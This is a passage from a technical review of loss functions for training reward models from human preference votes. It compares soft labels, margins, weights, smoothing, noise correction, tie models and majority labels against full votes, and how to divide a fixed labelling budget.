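Wang and colleagues (2024) compared using annotators' reported strength of preference, from 1 to 3, as a margin and as a weight. When the reported strength is 3 and the model scores the chosen response 1 higher than the rejected one, the margin loss is 2.13 and the weighted loss 0.94. When it instead scores the rejected response 3 higher, the margin loss is 6.00 and the weighted loss 9.15. They prefer the weight because it concentrates the loss on mistakes, and worry that a high loss on a correct prediction could push the model away from it. However,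 the margin loss on a correctly ranked pair still falls as the gap widens, so any harm would have to come through other pairs that share the same parameters. They also argue that annotation errors are more common among slight preferences, which the weight makes less influential. Wang and colleagues (2025) adopted the weighted loss for their later reward models.

The names of these losses don't reliably indicate their formulas. In Wang and colleagues' scaled Bradley–Terry loss, the factor multiplies the whole loss, not the reward gap inside the sigmoid. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) defines a "Bradley-Terry loss with margin", but its margin of 1, 3 or 10 also multiplies the loss. Subtracting that margin inside the sigmoid would give a quite different loss.

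The squared loss has a finite minimiser even for unanimous pairs. With c = 2, its target, cw, approximates the soft-label minimiser when the votes are close to even, because ln(p̂/(1 − p̂)) is about 2w for small w. The target for a 4–1 pair is 1.2, compared with 1.39 under the soft-label loss. For a 9–1 pair it is 1.6 instead of 2.20, and for a unanimous pair it is 2 instead of infinity. Bareilles and colleagues derive this loss, up to a constant, from the same family as the BT loss by letting comparisons follow a normal distribution. Its drawback is that it penalises gaps that are too wide as well as too narrow, so it pulls a unanimous pair that other data would place 4 apart back towards a gap of 2.

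Furuta and colleagues also propose a geometric version of the squared loss, w²(Δ − c)². The net vote sets the weight instead of the target, so if a pair's Δ can vary freely, the loss is lowest at Δ = c whether the votes were 4–1 or 5–0.

### Label smoothing as extra votes

Even the soft-label loss has no finite minimiser for a 3–0 pair. One remedy is to add α imaginary votes to each side, which gives the target

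(k + α)/(n + 2α).

With α = 1, the 3–0 record becomes 4–1, so the target is 0.8 and the gap that minimises the loss falls from infinity to ln 4 ≈ 1.39. With α = 0.5, the target is 0.875 and the gap is ln 7 ≈ 1.95. The imaginary votes add α[ℓ(Δ) + ℓ(−Δ)] to the loss, which pulls the gap towards zero in the same way as real votes that cancel each other. The target is also the posterior mean of the probability that a voter prefers A, given a Beta(α, α) prior.

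Ordinary label smoothing replaces a target q with (1 − 2ε)q + ε for a fixed ε, so a label of 1 becomes 1 − ε. Adding α extra votes to each side has the same effect with ε = α/(n + 2α), which shrinks as the number of real votes, n, grows.

| Votes | Target with α = 1 | Gap | Target with fixed ε = 0.1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 3–0 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
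| 30–0 | 0.97 | 3.43 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 4–1 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 1.05 |

Fixed smoothing gives a pair with one vote the same label as a pair with thirty unanimous votes, so it suits datasets where every pair has the same number of votes. For the α imaginary votes added to each response to count like real votes across a dataset, each pair's cross-entropy must also be weighted by n + 2α. Smoothing can be too strong, because a network already learns from similar pairs. If those pairs show that responses like A usually win, the imaginary votes for B move the prediction away from what the real votes support.

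*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses the name "conservative DPO" for DPO with a fixed ε, while Furuta and colleagues use it for DPO with a separate soft label for each pair.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

Smoothing moves the target towards 0.5, but if dissent comes from random mistakes, the target should move away from 0.5. Suppose a share p of clean votes would favour A, but each vote flips with probability ε. The expected share of recorded votes for A is then (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). Setting this equal to the observed share p̂ and solving for p gives the estimate (p̂ − ε)/(1 − 2ε). With ε = 0.1, the 4–1 pair's target rises from 0.8 to 0.875 and its minimising gap from 1.39 to 1.95, whereas fixed smoothing with the same ε lowers the gap to 1.05.

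Ray Chowdhury and colleagues make this correction vote by vote. For a recorded vote for A, their loss is

[(1 − ε)ℓ(Δ) − εℓ(−Δ)]/(1 − 2ε) = ℓ(Δ) − εΔ/(1 − 2ε).

They prove that the corrected loss, averaged over random flips, equals the loss on the clean vote. Its slope differs from that of the ordinary loss by the constant −ε/(1 − 2ε), so training pushes harder toward each recorded vote, which is the wrong direction when the vote was flipped. Flips are the minority, so the average is still correct, but the variance rises. For a given clean vote, the variance of the corrected loss is ε(1 − ε)Δ²/(1 − 2ε)², which is 0.14Δ² at ε = 0.1 and 6Δ² at ε = 0.4. By their bounds, training needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as it would without flips, or 25 times as much at ε = 0.4. Averaging n votes whose flips are independent divides the variance by n.

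The corrected loss can also fall without limit. That happens whenever the vote fraction exceeds 1 − ε, and a single vote, with its fraction of 1, always exceeds it. The bounds assume that the parameters stay within a fixed range. A safer formula puts the noise into the prediction,

−log[(1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ)],

as Christiano and colleagues did when they assumed that people sometimes answer at random. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues object that this loss is biased, because its average over flips differs from the clean loss. But a biased loss can still have the right minimiser. When the vote fraction lies between ε and 1 − ε, setting the prediction equal to p̂ gives the same gap as the corrected loss, and the value never becomes negative. They also show, again by Jensen's inequality, that the conservative loss is an upper bound on this one.

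Their main experiment used GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They built 12,000 pairs whose rewards clearly differed, used 10,000 for training, and flipped each preference with probability 0.4. They then either trained the language model directly with a DPO-type loss or trained a reward model first and optimised against it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Mean rewards, with 0.99 for training on clean data by either route, were:

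| Loss | Direct training | Reward model, then PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Conservative | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Noise-corrected | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The correction gave better results by both routes, on data that matched its assumption exactly. The flip rate of real votes is unknown, and it can't be worked out from the vote fraction alone. A 4–1 record fits a true preference of 80% with no flips as well as it fits a unanimous preference with 20% flips. The rate may also differ between votes for A and votes for B, as when an LLM judge favours the first response. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) allows for two rates. If votes for A flip with probability a and votes for B with probability b, the corrected share is (p̂ − b)/(1 − a − b). For the 4–1 pair this is 0.86 when a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, and 1 when the rates are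 swapped.

### Ties as a third outcome

Counting a tie as half a vote for each side keeps the two-outcome BT model, while the Rao–Kupper model adds a tie as a third outcome. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) writes the Rao–Kupper model in terms of the reward gap Δ. A wins with probability σ(Δ − α), B wins with probability σ(−Δ − α), and the remaining probability is that of a tie. Training can estimate the positive threshold α from the whole dataset. Setting α = 0 rules out ties and recovers the BT model.

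The loss for a win is ℓ(Δ − α), which is a margin loss with m = α. In statistical terms, the margin is how large the perceived difference must be before a voter names a winner. The tie probability is (e^(2α) − 1)σ(Δ − α)σ(−Δ − α), so up to a constant the loss for a tie is ℓ(Δ − α) + ℓ(−Δ − α). A tie therefore acts like a full vote for each side, both with a margin, whereas the half-vote rule gives each side half a vote with no margin. At Δ = 2 and α = 0.8, a tie pulls the scores together with a slope of 0.71, compared with 0.38 for two half-votes.

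For the earlier pair with three votes for A, one for B and two ties, counting each tie as half a vote for each side gave a gap of 0.69. Fitted to this pair alone, the Rao–Kupper model would match all three vote shares exactly, with α and the gap both about 0.80. In a real dataset all pairs share α, so the gap for this pair also depends on how often people declare ties on other pairs.

The other common choice, Davidson's model, gives A, B and a tie probabilities proportional to e^(Δ/2), e^(−Δ/2) and a constant ν. Taking the negative logarithm and averaging over votes gives

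log(e^(Δ/2) + e^(−Δ/2) + ν) − (q − 1/2)Δ

plus a constant, where q is the vote fraction with ties as half-votes. For a fixed ν, the half-vote fraction therefore contains everything the votes reveal about the gap. The half-vote rule then records the right number, but the BT loss fits too small a gap to it, because it leaves out ν.

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that a model without ties mismeasures the strength of preferences, and proposes a correction. It lists the lack of human-labelled preference data with ties as a limitation. MultiPref records ties from several annotators per pair, so it would suit a comparison of these models with half-votes.

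### Whether fitting the vote fraction is the right goal

Furuta and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the soft-label loss, which they call objective mismatch. The loss trains a model to reproduce the vote fractions, but a language model's task is to produce good responses. Text generation often uses the model's most probable output, which can be poor even when the model fits preferences accurately.

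They illustrate it with a problem with 100 possible actions and a reward that is linear in the action's index. The 500,000 training samples cluster around actions 20 and 70. They labelled pairs of samples with the BT model, trained a reward function with each loss, and computed the resulting policy by multiplying the data distribution by e^r, where r is the learned reward. With the soft-label loss, the policy's most probable action lay in the low-reward cluster. Majority labels and the scaled loss moved probability to the high-reward region.

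In their language-model experiments, the researchers got the soft labels from PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, by averaging the probability it gave each verdict over both orders of the responses. They then trained the smaller PaLM 2-XS and had PaLM 2-L judge its outputs against reference responses that PaLM 2-L had also written. The last row of the table uses only pairs with labels below 0.8.

| Win rate (%) | Majority label (DPO) | Soft label (conservative DPO) | Scaled gap (geometric DPO) |
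|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9 | 17.2 | 19.3 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 86.2 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 75.4 | 75.0 | 77.7 |
| Plasma Plan (everyday planning) | 83.2 | 76.0 | 85.5 |
| Plasma Plan, contested pairs | 84.8 | 68.6 | 86.9 |

The soft-label loss did worst where contested pairs dominated. With squared losses, however, the soft target beat the majority label on the contested planning pairs, 52.4% to 47.6%, and the geometric version won 54.1%. PaLM 2-L both produced all these labels and acted as judge, so the results concern how well each loss transfers that model's preferences. The paper leaves human votes to future work.

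The ranking changed when the researchers used the trained models to predict which plan the judge would prefer, as a reward model does. Majority-label DPO correctly classified 94.0% of planning pairs that resembled the training data, but only 61.6% when one response came from GPT-4 and 66.3% when one came from GPT-3.5. Conservative DPO, which had produced the weakest planner, was the most accurate on average.

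This suggests that the objection can be answered, because a reward model and a policy need different things. In DPO the fitted model also generates the text, but a developer who trains a reward model decides separately how strongly to optimise against it. In standard RLHF the ideal policy is proportional to the reference distribution times e^(r/β), so a smaller β gives the reward more influence. Suppose the reference model produces a poor response four times as often as a good one, and the true reward gap is 1. With β = 1 the good response becomes e ≈ 2.7 times more likely relative to the poor one, which isn't enough to overtake it. With β = 0.5 the factor is 7.4, and the good response becomes the more probable of the two. In the 100-action problem β was in effect fixed at 1, so a loss that inflates the rewards had an advantage that accurate rewards could have gained from a smaller β. Inflating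 the rewards acts like lowering β, but by an amount that varies from pair to pair and that the developer doesn't choose.

The film-review experiment offers some support for this reply. Conservative smoothing did worse than the standard loss in direct training (0.83 against 0.88) but better when it trained a reward model for PPO (0.87 against 0.78). However, the experiment covered only one synthetic task with a single vote per pair, and rewards varied widely between generated reviews. The reply also depends on developers adjusting β. If they keep the usual value after switching to a soft-label reward model, the model's smaller reward gaps will move the policy less, and they may wrongly blame the labels.

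### Confidence weights in recent experiments

Afsharrad and colleagues provide the closest comparison of these losses on reward models. They trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, using the reported strength of preference as a margin, as a weight, or as a soft label between 0.65 and 0.95. Their own method is an ordered logit, which places learned thresholds along the reward gap so that each interval corresponds to one answer on the scale. With only three answers (A, tie, B) and symmetric thresholds, it is the Rao–Kupper model. Averaging their published scores over the six combinations of model and dataset gives:

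| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.754 | 0.628 |
| Weight | 0.767 | 0.620 |
| Soft label | 0.738 | 0.599 |
| Ordered logit (symmetric) | 0.785 | 0.638 |

Both benchmarks test whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Soft labels do worst on average, but margin, weight and soft label each beat the other two in at least one combination on each benchmark. The researchers also set the soft labels by assigning numbers to phrases such as "slightly better", so the labels may not match the share of people who prefer the response.

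The soft-label model did best of these three on a different measure, how accurately it predicted the strength of preference. The researchers froze the reward models trained from Llama on HelpSteer2, fitted thresholds to their reward gaps, and tested the predictions on 448 held-out pairs. The average error was 1.73 levels for soft labels, 2.18 for margins and 2.67 for weights. This fits the theory that soft labels preserve the size of a preference, but a model that made cautious predictions near the middle of the scale would also have a low average error. The margin model predicted the exact level more often than the soft-label model (16.1% against 12.9%). The ordered logit, which learned its thresholds during training, had an average error of 1.06 levels.

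The net-vote weight also works when the confidence comes from a small model. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained language models of 125 million and 500 million parameters on 30% of a human preference dataset with the BT loss. They used these models to label the remaining 70% and weighted each pair by 2p − 1, where p was the small model's predicted probability that the chosen response was better. They then trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on the weighted pairs with three DPO-type losses, including the noise-corrected one.

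In the main comparison, across three datasets and two model families, weighting beat the same labels without weights in 16 of 18 cases, by 3.4 percentage points on average. The score is the share of prompts on which a separate reward model rated the trained model's response higher than the starting model's. Weighting averaged 72.3%, against 68.5% for keeping only the most confident 30% of pairs and 67.5% for the most confident 40%. In a comparison of formulas, 2p − 1 reached 72.7% and p alone 69.4%. The difference makes sense, because when the small model gives even odds on a pair, a weight of p still gives that pair half influence, while 2p − 1 gives it none.

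Each result comes from a single training run with a reward model as the judge. The confidence also comes from one model's score gap, so it may not behave like the vote fraction of several people. Afzali and colleagues call the weight well calibrated because it lies between 0 and 1, but being in that range doesn't show that a weight is calibrated. The small models agreed with human labels on only 63% to 69% of pairs, so much of the gain plausibly came from giving wrong labels less weight. When informed people disagree about a pair, their disagreement is a real finding, which a low weight would discard. The main experiments also leave out the most relevant alternative, the soft-label loss trained on the same probabilities.

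## How majority labels and full votes compare in accuracy and calibration

Training on majority labels drives a pair's score gap to infinity if that gap can be fitted independently of other pairs. The effect is milder and easier to predict in a reward model, which has to fit thousands of pairs with the same weights. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyses it for logistic regression. If the BT model is correct, training on all the votes ranks responses more accurately than training on majority labels, and it also gets the size of the gaps right. If the BT model is wrong, extra votes eventually stop improving the full-vote method but continue to improve the majority-label method.

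### Direction and scale

In their model, each example has a list of numerical features x, and each vote independently favours one of two classes with probability σ(⟨θ, x⟩), where ⟨θ, x⟩ is the sum of the features multiplied by the weights θ. This covers a simple kind of reward model. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features φ, such as the activations in a language model's last layer. Then

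Δ = ⟨θ, φ(A)⟩ − ⟨θ, φ(B)⟩ = ⟨θ, φ(A) − φ(B)⟩,

so x is the difference between the features of the two responses. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, trace this reduction of the BT model to logistic regression back to 1973. In what follows, N is the number of pairs and n, as before, is the number of votes on each. (Cheng and colleagues write n and m for these.)

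The direction of the weights θ determines the sign of every reward gap, and so which response ranks higher. Their length multiplies all the gaps by the same factor, which changes the predicted probabilities but not the ranking. Cheng and colleagues measure errors in direction and length separately. If the feature differences are spread evenly in all directions, the share of misranked pairs is the angle between the fitted and true weights divided by 180°, so an error of 18° misranks one pair in ten.

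Sun and colleagues argue that only the ranking matters for choosing the best of several responses, since any increasing transformation of the true reward gives the same response the highest score. The scale of the reward also matters if a developer uses the predicted probabilities or trains a policy against the reward.

Cheng and colleagues compare the methods when the feature differences follow a normal distribution:

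| | Full votes | Majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| BT model correct: variance of the direction | falls as 1/n | falls as 1/√n |
| BT model correct: scale | correct | too large by about √n |
| BT model wrong: variance of the direction | levels off as n grows | falls as 1/√n |
| BT model wrong: scale | off by a roughly constant factor | grows as √n |

Every variance in the table also falls as 1/N. If the rates held exactly from the first vote on, nine votes per pair would reduce the typical angular error to about 33% of its one-vote value with full votes, but only to 58% with majority labels.

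### What a majority label discards

The difference in rates comes from the pairs that are easy to judge. Fisher information measures how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity, and its inverse is the lowest variance that an unbiased estimate can have. One vote on a pair with gap Δ carries information σ(Δ)σ(−Δ), which is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.10 at Δ = 2. Independent votes add up, so nine votes carry nine times as much. For a majority label, let ρ(Δ) be the probability that the majority favours A. The information is then ρ′(Δ)²/[ρ(Δ)(1 − ρ(Δ))], which gives:

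| True gap | Nine votes | Majority of nine | Share kept | Share kept by a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 1.51 | 67% | 75% |
| 1 | 1.77 | 0.56 | 32% | 62% |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 3% | 37% |

At a gap of 2, the majority of nine votes carries less information about the size of the gap than a single vote does. Almost every such majority favours A, as it would at a gap of 3 or 4, but single votes go against A 12% of the time, and the gap can be estimated from that frequency. A majority label is informative only if the majority could easily have gone either way, which requires a gap of about 1/√n or less. The share of pairs with such small gaps also shrinks as 1/√n, so the majority labels for N pairs yield information of order N√n, compared with Nn for the full votes.

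*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) used a simulated annotator to compare ways of spending a limited labelling budget and found that pairs with small predicted reward gaps were the better choice.

The result therefore depends on how many pairs are close. Suppose the share of pairs whose vote probability lies within ε of 50% shrinks as ε^β. Cheng and colleagues show that the variance with majority labels then falls as n^−(1−β/2), while full votes keep the rate 1/n. The normal distribution has β = 1. If β is near 0, most pairs are nearly even and majority labels lose little accuracy. At β = 2, extra votes no longer reduce the variance with majority labels, and above 2 they increase it, because the labels become so consistent that they barely determine the weights. Filtering out contested pairs, as the HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference researchers did, pushes a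 dataset towards large β. Majority labels probably lose less accuracy on a dataset like MultiPref, where many votes split.

A different loss function can't recover the lost rate. Cheng and colleagues prove that no method using only majority labels can improve on the slower rate as n grows.

### How much majority labels inflate the gaps

Suppose each vote favours the better response with probability 0.7, which corresponds to a gap of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. A majority of three is right if all three votes are right or exactly two are:

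0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

The gap that predicts 78.4% is ln(0.784/0.216) ≈ 1.29. A majority of nine is right about 90.1% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 2.21. The annotators' preference is the same in all three cases, but the gap that fits the labels has grown by factors of 1.5 and 2.6. The same calculation for other vote probabilities gives:

| Probability that a vote is right | True gap | Gap from a majority of three | Gap from a majority of nine |
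|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.61 | 1.01 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 1.29 | 2.21 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.55 | 7.02 |

Majority labels inflate reward differences more for clear pairs than for close ones. For nearly even pairs with many votes, the normal approximation to the binomial gives a factor of √(2n/π), or about 0.8√n. For very clear pairs, the factor approaches (n + 1)/2, because a wrong majority needs that many wrong votes. A linear reward model cannot scale up clear pairs more than close ones, so fitting it produces a single compromise factor, which Cheng and colleagues prove is proportional to √n for large n.

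These gaps are finite, unlike that of a free pair, because the model pools many pairs and some of their majorities are wrong. For example, if 1,000 pairs have the same feature difference and three votes each, and each vote is right with probability 0.7, about 784 majority labels will favour the better response and 216 the worse one. The model must give all 1,000 pairs the same gap, so its loss is 1,000 times the cross-entropy with a target of 0.784, which is smallest when the gap is 1.29. The 216 mistaken labels limit the gap, as dissenting votes do in the soft-label loss. With 99 votes per pair, there would probably be no mistaken majorities, and the gap would again grow without limit.

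This also shows where the theory may fail for real reward models. A large network can often tell the 1,000 pairs apart and fit each label, right or wrong. Each pair's gap is then closer to a free parameter, and the gaps grow until regularisation or the end of training stops them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a model with many features relative to examples can often fit every label perfectly, in which case the limits they derive don't hold. The theory therefore predicts the factor √n only for models that can't memorise their labels. Full votes offer some protection even to a network that can, because the loss on a 4–1 pair is still smallest at a gap of 1.39, but unanimous pairs have no finite minimiser.

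A developer who knows the number of votes behind each label can correct the scale. With three votes, the majority favours A with probability s²(3 − 2s), where s = σ(Δ). Fitting this expression to the majority labels, instead of σ(Δ), corrects the gap in the example from 1.29 to 0.85. The correction is impossible without knowing the number of votes because, as Cheng and colleagues prove, for any choice of scale and any number of voters, some response curve produces exactly the same majority labels. Even with the right formula, the estimate of the scale gets noisier as n grows, because it relies on wrong majorities, which larger panels produce less often. The variance of the estimate is proportional to √n when β = 1.

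### When the Bradley–Terry model is wrong

The bottom half of Cheng and colleagues' table covers votes that don't follow the logistic curve, including votes from annotators who differ in reliability. All annotators still share the same θ, so they agree on what makes a response better and differ only in how consistently they vote for it.

If half the annotators vote according to the BT model and half vote at random, response A gets only 75% of the votes even when it is clearly better. Rescaling the reward gaps Δ can't make σ(Δ) level off at 0.75, so the best BT fit underestimates A's share on some pairs and overestimates it on others. Collecting more votes per pair gives more precise estimates of those shares but doesn't help the model match them.

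For the full-vote method, the variance of the direction is proportional to

(1/N)·(E[d²] + v/n),

where d is the difference between the predicted probability and the true average vote share, and v is the average variance of a single vote. Only the second term falls as n grows. The two are equal at n₀ = v/E[d²], and beyond that point further votes on the same pairs bring little. More pairs still reduce both terms.

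The formula suggests that small panels are usually well below n₀. Sun and colleagues note that if the noise in the BT model is normal rather than Gumbel, the votes follow Thurstone's model, which replaces σ with the cumulative normal curve. After rescaling, the two curves differ by less than one percentage point, so n₀ is over 1,000 in this case.

Random voters do more damage. If half the annotators vote at random and the others follow the BT model with normally distributed gaps of standard deviation 4, the best fit misses the vote shares by about 6 percentage points (root mean square). That gives an n₀ of about 40, whereas an error of 20 points would give about 5. So with three to five votes per pair, robustness is a reason to prefer majority labels only if the BT model fits very badly.

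Majority labels also don't follow the logistic curve, but this matters less here. As long as voters are at least slightly more likely to choose the response with the higher reward, nearly every majority will favour it when there are many votes, whatever the shape of the curve. Only pairs with a reward difference in a narrow band around zero get inconsistent labels, and the width of that band shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of votes per pair.

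Both methods still converge on the right direction as N grows, as long as the part of the feature difference that determines the reward is independent of the rest of it. Otherwise, a wrong curve can also bias the direction, and more pairs would not correct the bias.

Cheng and colleagues also show that full votes improve from the 1/√n rate back to the 1/n rate if a developer can accurately estimate each annotator's reliability and build it into the loss.

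### Experiments with real and simulated votes

In the October 2026 revision of their paper, Cheng and colleagues test these predictions on three image datasets, using logistic regression on features from a pretrained network.

The BlueBirds dataset has 108 photographs of two similar species, each with 39 labels from crowdworkers. The researchers reduced the features from 2,048 dimensions to 25, varied the number of labellers from 1 to 35, and repeated the experiment 100 times. Accuracy improved with more labellers under both methods, but full votes gave lower classification error than majority labels. They also gave lower calibration error, measured as the difference in log-odds between the prediction and the labellers' vote share.

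CIFAR-10H has about 50 labels for each of 10,000 small images in ten classes, which the researchers turned into ten yes-or-no problems. More than 80% of the images had unanimous labels, and majority labels and full votes gave nearly the same results on the whole dataset. The researchers then kept only the 441 images on which at most 90% of labellers agreed. On these, full votes again improved more than majority labels as labellers were added. Preference data should behave similarly, so full votes should add nothing when filtering has left only unanimous pairs.

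The third dataset has 60,000 images and simulated labellers, whose accuracy the researchers could adjust. On this dataset they also tested two established methods, Dawid–Skene and GLAD, which estimate how reliable each labeller is and infer a label for each image. Both gave lower test error than majority voting, and the error was lower still when the classifier trained on their estimated probabilities instead of their single best label. Training on full votes gave the lowest error, but the simulation favoured this approach because the fitted model had the same form as the one that generated the votes.

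None of these datasets contains preferences between responses. The closest comparison on preference data comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either majority labels or every vote as a separate training example. They tested the models on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. Even the models trained on every vote gave about as large a reward gap to pairs on which annotators' preferences diverged as to pairs on which they agreed.

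This limits what full votes can achieve, though it doesn't contradict the theory. A vote fraction in the training set measures how contested that pair was, but for a new pair the network has to predict disagreement from the text. If it can't, it minimises its expected loss by giving contested and clear pairs similar, moderate reward gaps. Full votes could then still improve the average scale of the gaps while leaving contested pairs badly calibrated.

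### Finer labels on the same pairs

Liu and colleagues prove that, among labels with the same mean, finer ones have a lower Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a model overfits. This measure is defined by multiplying each training pair's loss by a random sign, +1 or −1, and taking the largest average signed loss that any reward model in the class can reach. The Rademacher complexity is the expected value of that maximum over the random signs and the possible datasets. It is high if the class is flexible enough for its losses to correlate with the random signs.

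The measure matters because it limits the difference between training performance and performance on new data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss of every model in the class exceeds its training loss by at most

2R + √(ln(1/δ)/N),

where R is the Rademacher complexity.

A label Z is finer than a label Z′ if the two can be generated jointly so that the average of Z′ given Z is always Z. Liu and colleagues call Z a hierarchical expectation of Z′. For any fixed set of signs, each reward model's signed sum of losses is affine in the labels, so the maximum over models is convex in the labels. By Jensen's inequality, replacing Z′ with its conditional average Z cannot increase the expected maximum.

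Vote fractions satisfy the definition. If k of the n votes on a pair favour A, a vote picked at random from them favours A with probability k/n, so its average, given the vote fraction, is that fraction. Likewise, the fraction from five votes refines the fraction from three of them chosen at random. The theorem does not cover majority labels, which have a different mean.

The theorem shows that the complexity doesn't increase, but it doesn't show how much it falls. If the five votes on a pair are always identical, the vote fraction equals a single vote and the complexity doesn't fall at all. The theorem also compares labels on the same N pairs, so the five-vote fractions require five times as many votes as the single-vote labels.

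Liu and colleagues simulated the labels in their experiments. They used Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a 27-billion-parameter reward model, to score pairs from the preference dataset it had been trained on. They divided each score gap by 20/3 to make the preferences less one-sided, then converted it to a probability, which they called the oracle label. From this they drew binary, three-level (0, 0.5, 1) and five-level (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1) labels, all with the oracle probability as their mean. They trained two small models, with five runs for each setting. They measured in-distribution accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset and out-of-distribution accuracy on RewardBench.

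| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B, in-distribution | Llama 3.2 1B, out-of-distribution | Gemma 2 2B, in-distribution | Gemma 2 2B, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.933 | 0.767 | 0.937 | 0.824 |
| Three-level | 0.936 | 0.802 | 0.938 | 0.858 |
| Five-level | 0.937 | 0.810 | 0.937 | 0.858 |
| Oracle probability | 0.938 | 0.819 | 0.940 | 0.870 |

On familiar data, the differences are about as small as the variation between runs. On RewardBench, oracle labels add about five percentage points, and three levels provide at least two thirds of that gain. With a hinge loss, the corresponding gain for Llama was smaller, from 0.758 to 0.780.

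Each of the finer labels was also as precise as the average of several votes. A label that takes one of two values a and b, with mean p between them, has variance (p − a)(b − p). At p = 0.7, the variance is 0.21 for a single vote, 0.06 for the three-level label and 0.02 for the five-level one. The three-level label is therefore as precise as the average of 3.5 votes, the five-level label as the average of 10.5, and the oracle label as the average of an unlimited number. The experiment supports the theorem, but it does not hold the total number of votes equal, so it doesn't show whether five votes on one pair are better than one vote on each of five pairs. The simulated voters also follow the logistic curve exactly, which real annotators may not.

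A second experiment used 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties, which makes it a test of scale inflation. Under the three-level rule, a pair with an oracle probability above 0.5 gets a label of 1 or 0.5. Without ties, every label therefore favors the response that the simulator prefers, as the majority vote of a very large panel would.

| Share of ties | Llama, loss against oracle | Llama, out-of-distribution accuracy | Gemma, loss against oracle | Gemma, out-of-distribution accuracy |
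|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.04 | 0.766 | 6.48 | 0.832 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 0.767 | 0.60 | 0.849 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.755 | 0.58 | 0.828 |
| 75% | 0.53 | 0.775 | 0.61 | 0.824 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.442 | 0.69 | 0.493 |

A model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.69. The models trained without ties do worse than that, even though they rank over 92% of the in-distribution pairs correctly. That combination requires enormous gaps, so that the few wrong predictions are extremely costly. Adding 25% ties removes most of the problem, because ties pull the gaps towards zero. Liu and colleagues conclude that some ties improve learning, and in-distribution accuracy did rise by one or two points, but out-of-distribution accuracy shows no consistent trend. The clearer benefit is to calibration. (The losses aren't comparable with those in the first experiment, where even the oracle labels gave 0.57.)

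### Spending a fixed number of votes

With V votes in total, a developer can collect n votes on each of N = V/n pairs. Substituting this into Cheng and colleagues' rates gives the variance of the direction, up to constants:

| | Full votes | Majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| BT model correct | 1/V | √n/V |
| BT model wrong | (1 + n/n₀)/V | √n/V |

For a fixed total number of votes, collecting more votes per pair (a larger n) doesn't help in any of the four cases. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct and the loss uses every vote, the variance depends only on that total. In the other three cases, the variance is lowest with one vote per pair, where a majority label and a full vote are the same. The robustness of majority labels is therefore useful when a fixed set of pairs already has several votes each, but it isn't a reason to collect several votes per pair.

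This conclusion assumes that votes are independent, that new pairs resemble the old ones, and that the model is simple enough for the rates to apply. The rates for majority labels also assume β = 1 and large n. The variance here concerns only ranking. The conclusion also assumes that new pairs are free, which is often the least realistic assumption.

Suppose instead that preparing a new pair costs as much as c votes, so that V is now a total budget of N(c + n). For full votes under a correct model, the variance becomes (1 + c/n)/V, so more votes per pair always help, but only slightly once n is several times c. The best n is c for majority labels and √(c·n₀) for full votes under a wrong model. In the example with random voters, where n₀ was about 40, the second formula gives roughly six votes per pair if a new pair costs as much as one vote, and roughly three if it costs a quarter as much.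 When a language model writes the responses and people judge them, c is probably small. It is larger if good prompts are scarce, or if an LLM judge makes votes cheaper than responses.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) derives an error bound for reward models when a budget is split between the number of raters and the number of examples per rater. With a fixed set of raters, part of the error remains however many examples each rater judges, and the bound is lowest with one example per rater. Recruiting that many people would be hard in practice, but the result favours using many raters over collecting many judgements from a few.

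No study seems to have directly tested the trade-off between more labels and more accurate labels on preference data. Sun and colleagues varied the quantity and error rate of annotations over more than 12,000 training runs, but as separate factors. Such a grid could answer the question for majority labels if it included settings that use the same number of votes. For example, if each vote is 70% accurate, three single-vote labels take as many votes as one majority label that is 78.4% accurate.

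Evidence from related tasks mostly favours labelling more items over collecting more votes on each. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) predicts how panels of annotators label emotions in three dialogue datasets. On one of them, IEMOCAP, revealing a first additional vote on an item reduced the prediction loss by 0.583, and revealing a second reduced it by only 0.221. In simulations with a fixed budget, spreading votes over more items beat concentrating them on fewer in all 15 settings, and the difference was significant in 14. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that human evaluations ranked systems more consistently with one rating per document than with two ratings per document on half as many documents.

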